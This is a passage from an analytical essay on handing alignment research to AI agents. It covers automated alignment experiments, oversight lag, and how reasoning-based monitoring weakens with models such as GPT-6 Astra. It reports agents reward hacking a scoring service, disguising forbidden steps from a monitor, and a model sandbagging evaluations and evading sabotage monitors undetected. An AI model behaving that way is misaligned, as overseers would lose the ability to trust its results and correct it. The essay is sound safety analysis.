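| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

With ten papers, an assessor who overlooks the shared assumption underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. Ninety more papers that use the assumption would leave the risk at 9.1%, but one equally strong study that doesn't use it would lower the risk to about 3.2%.

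The assessor may not know that the papers share an assumption. Copies of Agent 1 might all think in terms of one theory without stating it, and human reviewers might hold the same theory. A shared assumption can also stop being true. If Agent 2 learns to influence its own training, every paper that treated this as out of scope becomes unreliable at once. People could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but they would then depend on the agent's judgement.

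### The remedies that Bowkis and colleagues propose

Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, because people can't safely correct a wrong assessment after release. They consider two ways to train agents to do this.

The first is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on related tasks they can grade and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, Agent 1 might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure. Developers also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over, because nobody can grade the target task.

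The second is scalable oversight, in which a method such as debate breaks a hard question into parts that people can judge. Some parts will still need judgement. One might be how far the results of an experiment on a small deceptive model apply to Agent 2. The parts must also be recombined, which debate handles well for a deductive argument, because a judge can reject the conclusion after finding one bad step. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that may depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them.

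They suggest testing new methods on tasks that an expert can grade but a non-expert can't, and on research that people finished after the AI system's training data ends. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the score would be the quality of its predictions. People could then read a handful of studies instead of thousands and would have fewer connections to track. But the score measures agreement with the original research, so if all the original papers share a false assumption, a perfect summary will contain it too.

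### Agents that supervise a strong model with a weak one

AI systems have begun to do some alignment research, and experiments published in 2026 show how people check it in practice. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes AI agents that had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem resembling the supervision of systems smarter than people. In its announcement of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI company Anthropic asks whether AI models can help alignment researchers as they already help to develop their own successors.

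The score measures how much of the accuracy gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers a method closes. If those models are right 60% and 80% of the time, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of judgements about chat answers, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents, each running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

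The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They could submit answers to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which made the weak model's judgements unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and after they blocked some, the agents found others.

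Wen and colleagues could recognise a trick because they knew what an honest solution had to use. They tested two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data, and one worked on both mathematics and coding while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their adaptation was the cause, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences.

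The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only to get good results will produce ideas that are hard to verify. They conclude that designing good evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main obstacle.

Alignment research still seems to depend a good deal on people. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current research agents were not good enough at locating reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the intended task, so developers can't yet assume that one agent will find another's reward hacks.

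### Ten known failures and 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the same approach to ten behavioural failures in language models. They chose failures that were already widely studied and could be measured.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
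| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
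| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed ways to train a small open model, and shared their results. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any benchmark data.

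Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed. A method that raised the score from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower total when results are uneven. A method that closed 90%, 60% and 10% of three gaps would score 38%, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

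According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods mostly did well under Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents needed several benchmarks, because methods they optimised for only one did not generalise.

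Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

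Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing how well they worked. For each failure, there were about four human ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues reported the agents' best attempt, so the agents' score looks better partly because of luck. If every method were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of five points, the best of 150 methods would appear about 13 points better than it was, and the best of four about five points better.

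The scoring was hard on people who got only one attempt. An idea that helped on two benchmarks but slightly worsened a third would score zero, and its author could not revise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. The results for deception also look closer when the best ideas are compared. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas. It also says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

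Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. The agents are cheap enough for this. At $4 an hour each for model use, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours at $150 an hour. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't show that agents could manage without human ideas, because all of them had read the same survey of research, most of it presumably done by people.

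### Aligning a slightly stronger model

The experiment closest to a hand-over had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a general index of AI ability. The early version had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

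Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods. It also optimised for Petri audits, the same kind of test that produced the final score. In the main experiment, Petri was a separate check that the agents never optimised for. The 65% result is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on a test Sonnet 5 had not optimised for. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do next.

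Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in 1,601 of the main experiment's attempts and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent reran an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In other cases, it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of the methods they reported came from cheating.

Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating. If it failed to recognise a trick as a researcher, it would probably fail to recognise it as a monitor too, so the 2.4% figure is best read as the cheating that the model could find in its own copies. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts to cheat in its written reasoning. That reason for optimism would not apply to a researcher that reasoned in vectors instead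 of text.

### A failure that has no benchmark

These experiments show that people can check some automated alignment research by agreeing in advance on what to measure. Of the kinds of change in training methods described earlier, they cover growth and some refinement. The models were trained with known methods, and the larger ones were of the same general kind. The agents made known faults less common, but nobody asked them to align a system whose training had removed something the usual techniques rely on.

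Chen and colleagues made their claim more precise in a later version of their paper. They removed the word "reliably" from the title, which became *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had originally written that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they wrote that benchmarks chosen in advance decide this, which is more accurate because people had to use their judgement to build and validate the benchmarks.

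Method B could produce a failure that none of the ten benchmarks covers. For example, Agent 2 might follow two plans at once in its vectors while Agent 1's translator reports only one of them. Agent 2 might still give honest answers, refuse harmful requests and protect private information, so it could score well on all ten. Before a team of agents could start on 150 attempts to fix the problem, someone would have to notice the second plan, understand why the translator misses it, and find a way to measure how often this happens.

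Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, reduced the human preparation needed. Their agent starts with one example of bad behaviour, guesses what provokes it, and writes many similar requests along with harmless ones for comparison. It then trains the model and adjusts the training after each attempt. On a sycophancy test designed by other researchers, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. A Llama model of similar size, built by broadly similar methods, needed quite different treatment. The agent had to use 85% of its training budget to preserve the model's general abilities, and the improvement was much smaller.

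An agent of this kind could shorten the work on method B once someone has found an example of the new failure, but it can't start without one. Automated attacks can supply examples of faults that people already recognise. Zheng and colleagues' process repeatedly attacks and repairs a model, keeping the attacks that draw out an unsafe response. If its judge fails to flag an unsafe response, the process records no failure.

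Chen and colleagues accept that their agents have nothing to improve when no benchmark measures a failure. They suggest training a model to forecast new failures from the history of earlier AI systems, and building tools that turn a few examples into a full evaluation. The tools would help with method B once the first examples of a failure exist. Forecasting would be harder, because the model would learn from systems built by older methods, and their history would not include failures that only method B produces.

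The agents also relied on earlier research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. No such survey would exist for a training method that Agent 1 had discovered last month.

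Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts benchmark design as conceptual research. Agents can design and run experiments once people have settled on a goal, but there is no verifiable signal of progress in choosing that goal. He warns that if people understand how to train aligned systems better than how to measure alignment, optimising for the best available measure could produce a worse system than following the developer's best guess about training. He thinks the alignment problem would be close to solved if AI systems could do the conceptual work well.

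Developers could test how well agents notice new failures by using failures that people discovered after the agents' training data ends. They would give the agents the affected model and records of its behaviour, but no benchmark or description of the fault. The agents would have to report what was wrong and propose a way to measure it, and researchers could compare their answers with what people had found. An agent that can fix sycophancy in six hours but misses most of these faults would be a useful assistant for known problems, but people would still have to do much of the searching for new faults in Agent 2 after method B produced it.

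## Training methods put to use before oversight is ready

Researchers need time to find a new fault and work out how to measure and repair it. Premise 4 is that they will have enough time, because a working way to align systems trained with method B will exist before anyone uses the method on dangerous systems.

### A lag of four months

Oversight lag is the time between a training method's first use on powerful systems and the point when researchers can align systems trained with it. Suppose somebody discovers a method in month 0, a developer uses it at full scale in month 3, and researchers have a working alignment technique for it in month 7. The lag is four months, during which the developer runs its strongest systems without knowing how to align them.

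The technique took seven months to develop, and the researchers had a three-month head start while method B was still a small experiment, which left a lag of four months. There would have been no lag if the researchers had finished in three months, if the developer had waited until month 7, or if the researchers had done four months of the work before anyone discovered the method.

A lag of four months matters more if new methods come often. If a method like B appears once a year, the strongest systems run without proper oversight for a third of the time, and if one appears every four months, they run without it all the time.

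In practice, it is hard to say when a lag starts and ends. It can start well before release, because dangerous use can begin during testing. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The lag ends only when the technique works. If a lag starts in month 3 and the developer's staff accept a faulty translator in month 7, everyone will think the lag lasted four months. If the staff then discover the fault in month 12, the lag was at least nine months.

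### Who finds the method

The delegation argument is most convincing if Agent 1 finds method B, but other people or systems might find it first. The table uses invented dates and varies only who discovers the method. It assumes that alignment work always takes seven months from when the developer's researchers learn of the method.

| Who finds method B | What happens next | First full-scale use | Working technique | Lag |
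|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | It reports the method, and the developer waits | Month 7 | Month 7 | None |
| A human team or an automated search | The developer uses the method as soon as it can | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months |
| A rival with no aligned system | The developer learns of the method when the rival uses it | Month 3 | Month 10 | 7 months |
| The trained model itself | It changes how it learns while in use, and staff notice in month 5 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |

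Agent 1 can warn the developer that method B would stop people from reading a system's reasoning, and start on the translator before anyone trains Agent 2, but only if it notices the problem. If the developer runs 1,000 copies of Agent 1, one copy might add method B to the shared training code as an efficiency gain before another has checked how it affects oversight. The developer can also give alignment work first use of scarce resources. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many of the training and testing jobs for its new model paused until they met stricter security requirements, and moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure systems first.

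A human team with a deadline may not wait for the translator, and an automated search won't wait unless someone programs it to. It may also be unclear when a new method was discovered. If a search improves a training recipe through thirty small changes, each making the model's reasoning slightly less readable, nobody may realise the method is new until long after the developer has started using it.

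When a rival discovers a new training method, the developer loses its head start. Agent 1 might be an excellent alignment researcher, but it can't study a method that the rival keeps secret. Even when Agent 1 has an alignment technique for the method, the rival must be willing to use it. The delegation argument covers only the developer's own successor systems, but a rival's misaligned system endangers everyone.

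The last row is the most awkward for the delegation argument because it involves no hand-over. A language model can already save strategies, facts and code to a database and read them back later, so it can improve without any change to its weights. A more capable system might develop a much better way of learning from such notes, and Agent 1 might develop and use such a method on itself. This goes further than the learning after release described earlier, because no developer would have chosen how the system learns.

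A critic who debated Christiano in 2022 had a related worry: he expected systems with outside workspaces, such as notes on the internet, to represent what they know differently, so tools that inspect only the network would miss it. He thought aligning each system in the narrow sense would therefore not be enough, because the system would become part of something larger that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed that a model with a simple workspace can do kinds of thinking it can't do alone, but replied that if the first system is good at judging the safety of its own plans, those judgements should cover what it builds or joins. This works only if the system recognises its new way of learning as a change that needs judging.

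### Two reasons to expect a long lag

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems will start to work very well in areas far from their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expected their alignment not to carry over to those areas along with their abilities. In a follow-up post, he added that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system had before it, and that most research proposals neglected this problem.

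One reason training methods could be put to use before oversight is ready is that real-world results correct mistaken beliefs more reliably than mistaken goals. A system that misjudges the strength of a bridge can learn from the bridge's collapse, but a system whose goals differ slightly from its operators' goals gets no such correction and may achieve them.

If Soares is right, the head start in the example is much less useful. Researchers might spend months 0 to 3 aligning small systems trained with method B, but those systems would not yet have made the turn. The relevant work could begin only when a full-scale system existed, so the lag would be closer to seven months than four. Researchers also might not have seven months once a system had made the turn.

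Other people think that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Predicting what people would want in an unfamiliar situation may be easier for a system than bringing it about, much as a person can know that a friend wants a quiet house without being able to build one. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, partly reconciles the two positions by pointing out that they assume different amounts of AI autonomy and human supervision. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic, but it suggests some approaches that might work.

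I find this the most useful way to read the disagreement. If people or trusted systems supervise a new kind of learning as it happens, they can correct goals as well as abilities. They can't do this properly during an oversight lag, so a new method can produce the conditions Soares had in mind even if alignment usually generalises well.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a different reason in *Foom and Doom* (2025). He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, and thinks that alignment work on language models will not carry over to it. Under the earlier distinction between growth, refinement and removal, this change would be a removal for nearly every existing technique at once. Researchers would lose their tests as well as their training methods, and could infer little from a long record of success with language models.

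Agent 1 might still help, because a researcher can study a system very different from itself. If language models are good enough to discover the new kind of AI, they can probably do useful experiments on it. Otherwise, people will have to discover it, and Agent 1 may be too weak to contribute much to aligning it. Byrnes's prediction therefore weakens the delegation argument most if language models stop getting better at research just before someone finds a replacement for them.

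### Three replies

The history of AI gives some reason to expect gradual change. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen roughly threefold each year. They attribute this largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If each change improved efficiency by 5%, there would be about 22 a year, or one every 16 days, and alignment techniques would rarely have to handle a big jump in ability.

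A small gain in efficiency can badly weaken oversight. Letting a model reason in vectors instead of text might save 5% of its computation and leave a monitor with nothing to read. If one change in twenty had such an effect, a developer adopting twenty changes a year would meet about one a year, and its benchmark scores would not show which one. Genewein and colleagues don't assume that change will stay incremental, and they list paradigm shifts and recursive improvement among the possible routes from human-level AI to something far more capable.

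Another reply is that the most capable AI researchers should find new methods first, and that these will be aligned if careful developers are in the lead. Suppose Agent 1 discovers method B in month 0 and a rival discovers it *x* months later. The rival uses it at full scale in month 3 + *x*, and Agent 1 has an oversight technique in month 7. A four-month lead therefore removes the lag if the developer waits and the rival adopts the technique. Faster research would change all these dates, though not necessarily by the same proportion. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

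However, the lead has to be in the relevant research. A developer can have the best system overall, and a small laboratory that focused on one particular architecture can still develop it first. A rival can also learn of a method from a leak or a newspaper instead of discovering it.

I think Christiano gave Yudkowsky the strongest reply, which is that people can experiment first on systems too weak to do much damage. In the 2022 debate, he applied this to tools that depend on understanding a model's internals, and recommended looking for techniques that have no reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic. Yudkowsky expected that kind of failure when systems moved from the laboratory to real use, but Christiano asked why a new way of storing knowledge should appear just then.

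Early study works if the trends seen in weak systems continue in strong ones. Researchers can check this using one technique that developers depend on today.

### How reading the reasoning became an oversight tool

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps because a single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers of calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number at around 100 for the largest models, and models before 2024 would have failed at problems that needed more steps. Developers introduced the written steps, called the chain of thought, to make models more capable, but people or a second AI system acting as a monitor can also read them.

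*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching a model's actions and answers alone, but repeated the worry that new training procedures, data or scale might make the reasoning harder to monitor.

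Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good is a known danger, because the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expected that enough such pressure would cause one. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

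In March 2026, OpenAI reported a more encouraging result. It tested whether models could control how they wrote their reasoning, since a model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. Models did surprisingly badly. Larger models did somewhat better, but the improvement levelled off with size, and controllability fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. Anyone studying those models would have had reason to expect that monitoring their reasoning would still work after further training.

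### The dispute over Astra's design

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that such a model passes its calculations through the same group of layers several times without writing anything down between passes. Researchers call the unwritten intermediate results "neuralese". Looping in this way is a limited form of method B's reasoning in vectors. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so rivals have a strong reason to copy the design.

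*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several other experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about what would follow if its design became normal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. This is the case in the rival's row of the table, except that the rivals would have learned of the method from a careful developer's product.

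Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were all co-authors of the 2025 warning.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published its own findings on the day of the release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the measurements.

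In the main test, Astra performed a task and a monitor then answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tasks, OpenAI had inserted a hint, and the monitor had to say whether it changed Astra's answer. In others, the monitor had to say which steps Astra had taken, or whether Astra had cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI knew the right answers, and its score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor gains nothing by flagging everything.

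OpenAI gave the monitor three different views of each task:

| What the monitor could see | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Only the written reasoning | Worse at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more |
| Only the actions and final answers | Better |
| Everything | Generally worse |

Most of the decline in the first row occurred because Astra more often produced short or empty reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs. In two sets of tasks, longer reasoning didn't help. In one of these, a hint influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The improvement in the second row is partly misleading. In some tasks, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them, but in another, Astra was worse than Sol at hiding a violation.

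OpenAI also repeated its test of controllability, in which a model has to solve a problem while following an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among pieces of reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 had followed the instruction only 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%, while Astra did so 60.9% of the time. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could do this way may have grown about tenfold.

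In further tests, OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected by the monitors, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. It concluded that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, though Astra can now do more without writing out its reasoning. A specialised monitor with access to everything, set to allow many false alarms, caught nearly all of the sabotage.

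These results count against the argument that early versions show what later ones will do. In March, more training had made models worse at controlling their reasoning. With Astra, controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI said was unlike previous models, so extrapolating the March trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

OpenAI was still investigating the cause of the rise in controllability. It was fairly confident that it had not directly graded Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that the change in architecture was not responsible. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also examined whether the looped design was the cause. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese version of his article, he thought it more likely that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning.

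If so, a developer that relies on written reasoning could avoid looped designs and still lose much of the benefit just by improving its models. In the earlier terms, growth can cause the same loss as a removal, only more slowly.

### What OpenAI relies on instead

OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model itself to be better aligned. It called alignment the main protection against misbehaviour in a large public release, and wrote that "There is no substitute for this." As a second layer of protection, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use in which Astra can use external tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitor reads Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. The company also requires new models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely.

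Its main evidence of better alignment comes from a simulation that replayed 54,218 tasks its employees had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. If Astra is harder to monitor, that alone could lead to fewer flags. Ignoring false alarms, the two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. The measured decline in monitorability doesn't look that large, so I think some of the improvement is probably real, but its size can't be determined from the flags alone.

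Awareness of being tested is a further difficulty. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can only remove tasks where a model writes down its suspicion, and Astra writes down less. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and found high rates of such awareness. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

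The delegation argument has the same weakness, because a developer that can no longer read a system's reasoning must put more trust in its alignment after losing one of the best ways to check it. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. It was studying monitors that read a network's internal activity, training a model to confess, and training that encourages readable reasoning without teaching models to disguise it. It also said it would not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit.

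*Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, argues that within a year, reading the model's reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose for which OpenAI now uses it. Developers had foreseen this loss and warned of it in print in 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the replacements were still research projects.

### Later findings and a possible early warning

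In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues reported a more systematic study of how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing when the underlying network was better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture also had this effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

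The finding on architecture doesn't contradict OpenAI's September statement, which was about control over the reasoning, not the ability to do without it. But it supports the critics' concern that companies copying the looped design could make monitoring harder. Both measurements are indirect. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the researchers stressed that control over written reasoning does not prove an intention to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

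The study also suggests that a sharp fall in perplexity would warn developers, before they finished training a new system, that the system might need to write down less of its reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text, and it is lower when the predictions are better. In November, OpenAI proposed that companies share this figure as a basis for common safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

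That would give alignment researchers an earlier start on only part of the problem. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that differences in data and in how models divide up text make companies hard to compare. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which comes later, so developers would also have to repeat the controllability tests throughout that stage.

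## Whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than alignment

Some copies of Agent 1 can look for methods like B while others look for ways to align the systems those methods produce. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, an oversight lag of four months would shrink to about twelve days. Premise 5, that alignment work keeps pace with capability work, fails if AI speeds up the search for new methods much more than it speeds up alignment work.

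### How the human share limits the speed

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of research. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work, counted by the time people would have spent on it, and does it *s* times as fast as they would. People do the rest at their old speed. Then:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review of that code had become the new bottleneck.

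If AI works ten times as fast as people and does 90% of capability research, that research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. If it does 60% of alignment research, the factor is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. The 40% that people still do would then take up 87% of alignment research time, so making the AI faster would help very little.

Suppose that without AI help, a new generation of systems takes 12 months of capability work and 6 months of alignment work, and both start on the same day. Alignment work then finishes six months before capability work. With the uplifts above, capability work takes 2.3 months and alignment work takes 2.8, so alignment work finishes about two weeks later. A developer could easily wait two weeks. But if it starts on the next generation immediately, and its alignment researchers work on one generation at a time, the delay grows by about two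 weeks with each generation, so the sixth is ready before the fifth is aligned.

Capability research starts with twice as much work as alignment in this example, so alignment falls behind whenever the uplift for capability research is more than twice the uplift for alignment. The table holds AI's speed at ten times that of people and shows the share of alignment work that AI must do for alignment to finish on time.

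| Share of capability research done by AI | Capability uplift | Time for capability work | Share of alignment research AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 5.5 months | 9% |
| 70% | 2.7 | 4.4 months | 29% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 3.4 months | 49% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 months | 69% |
| 100% | 10 | 1.2 months | 89% |

When AI does 60% of capability research, people can do nearly all the alignment work by hand, but once AI does all capability research, its share of alignment work can be at most 11 percentage points lower.

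The AI's speed also matters. If AI still does 90% of capability work and 60% of alignment work, but is only three times as fast as people, capability work takes 4.8 months and alignment takes 3.6. At six times as fast, both take three months. At higher speeds alignment finishes after capability work, and with an infinitely fast AI it would take twice as long. A developer who checked early would see alignment finishing first, but could lose that lead as AI got faster, even if AI's share of each kind of research stayed the same.

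A developer could quickly raise AI's share of alignment work by having people stop checking what AI has done. Suppose this checking makes up half of the 40% that people do. If Agent 1 took it over, AI's share would rise to 80% and alignment would take 1.7 months, well ahead of capability work. But the developer would have met premise 5 by giving up premise 3, that people can tell whether alignment has succeeded.

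Anthropic already relies on AI for most of the monitoring of its research agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50. People could not feasibly review every flagged transcript, so the pressure to automate this review is already strong.

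### Limits on computing power

AI can write an experiment quickly, but computers still need time to run it. If capability researchers spend 5% of their original 12 months waiting for runs that AI can't shorten, capability work takes 2.8 months instead of 2.3, the same as alignment work. At 20%, it takes 4.2 months. Alignment researchers also wait for experiments. If both groups spend the same share of their original time waiting, alignment finishes first once that share passes about 7.5%.

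Computing power seems scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls it a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models to more secure systems. Over the following week, the share of its reinforcement learning hardware used for those models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. One would expect this if researchers had more experiments than processors to run them on.

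Automated research also speeds up only part of what makes AI systems stronger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, on top of the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together these raise effective computing power about 11-fold a year. A developer's AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. If algorithms improve 5.3 times as fast and the other two factors grow as before, a normal year's gain takes 4.1 months, rather than the 2.3 months it would take if all three sped up. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms, which would make it 3.5 months. Alignment takes less time in both cases, at 2.8 months.

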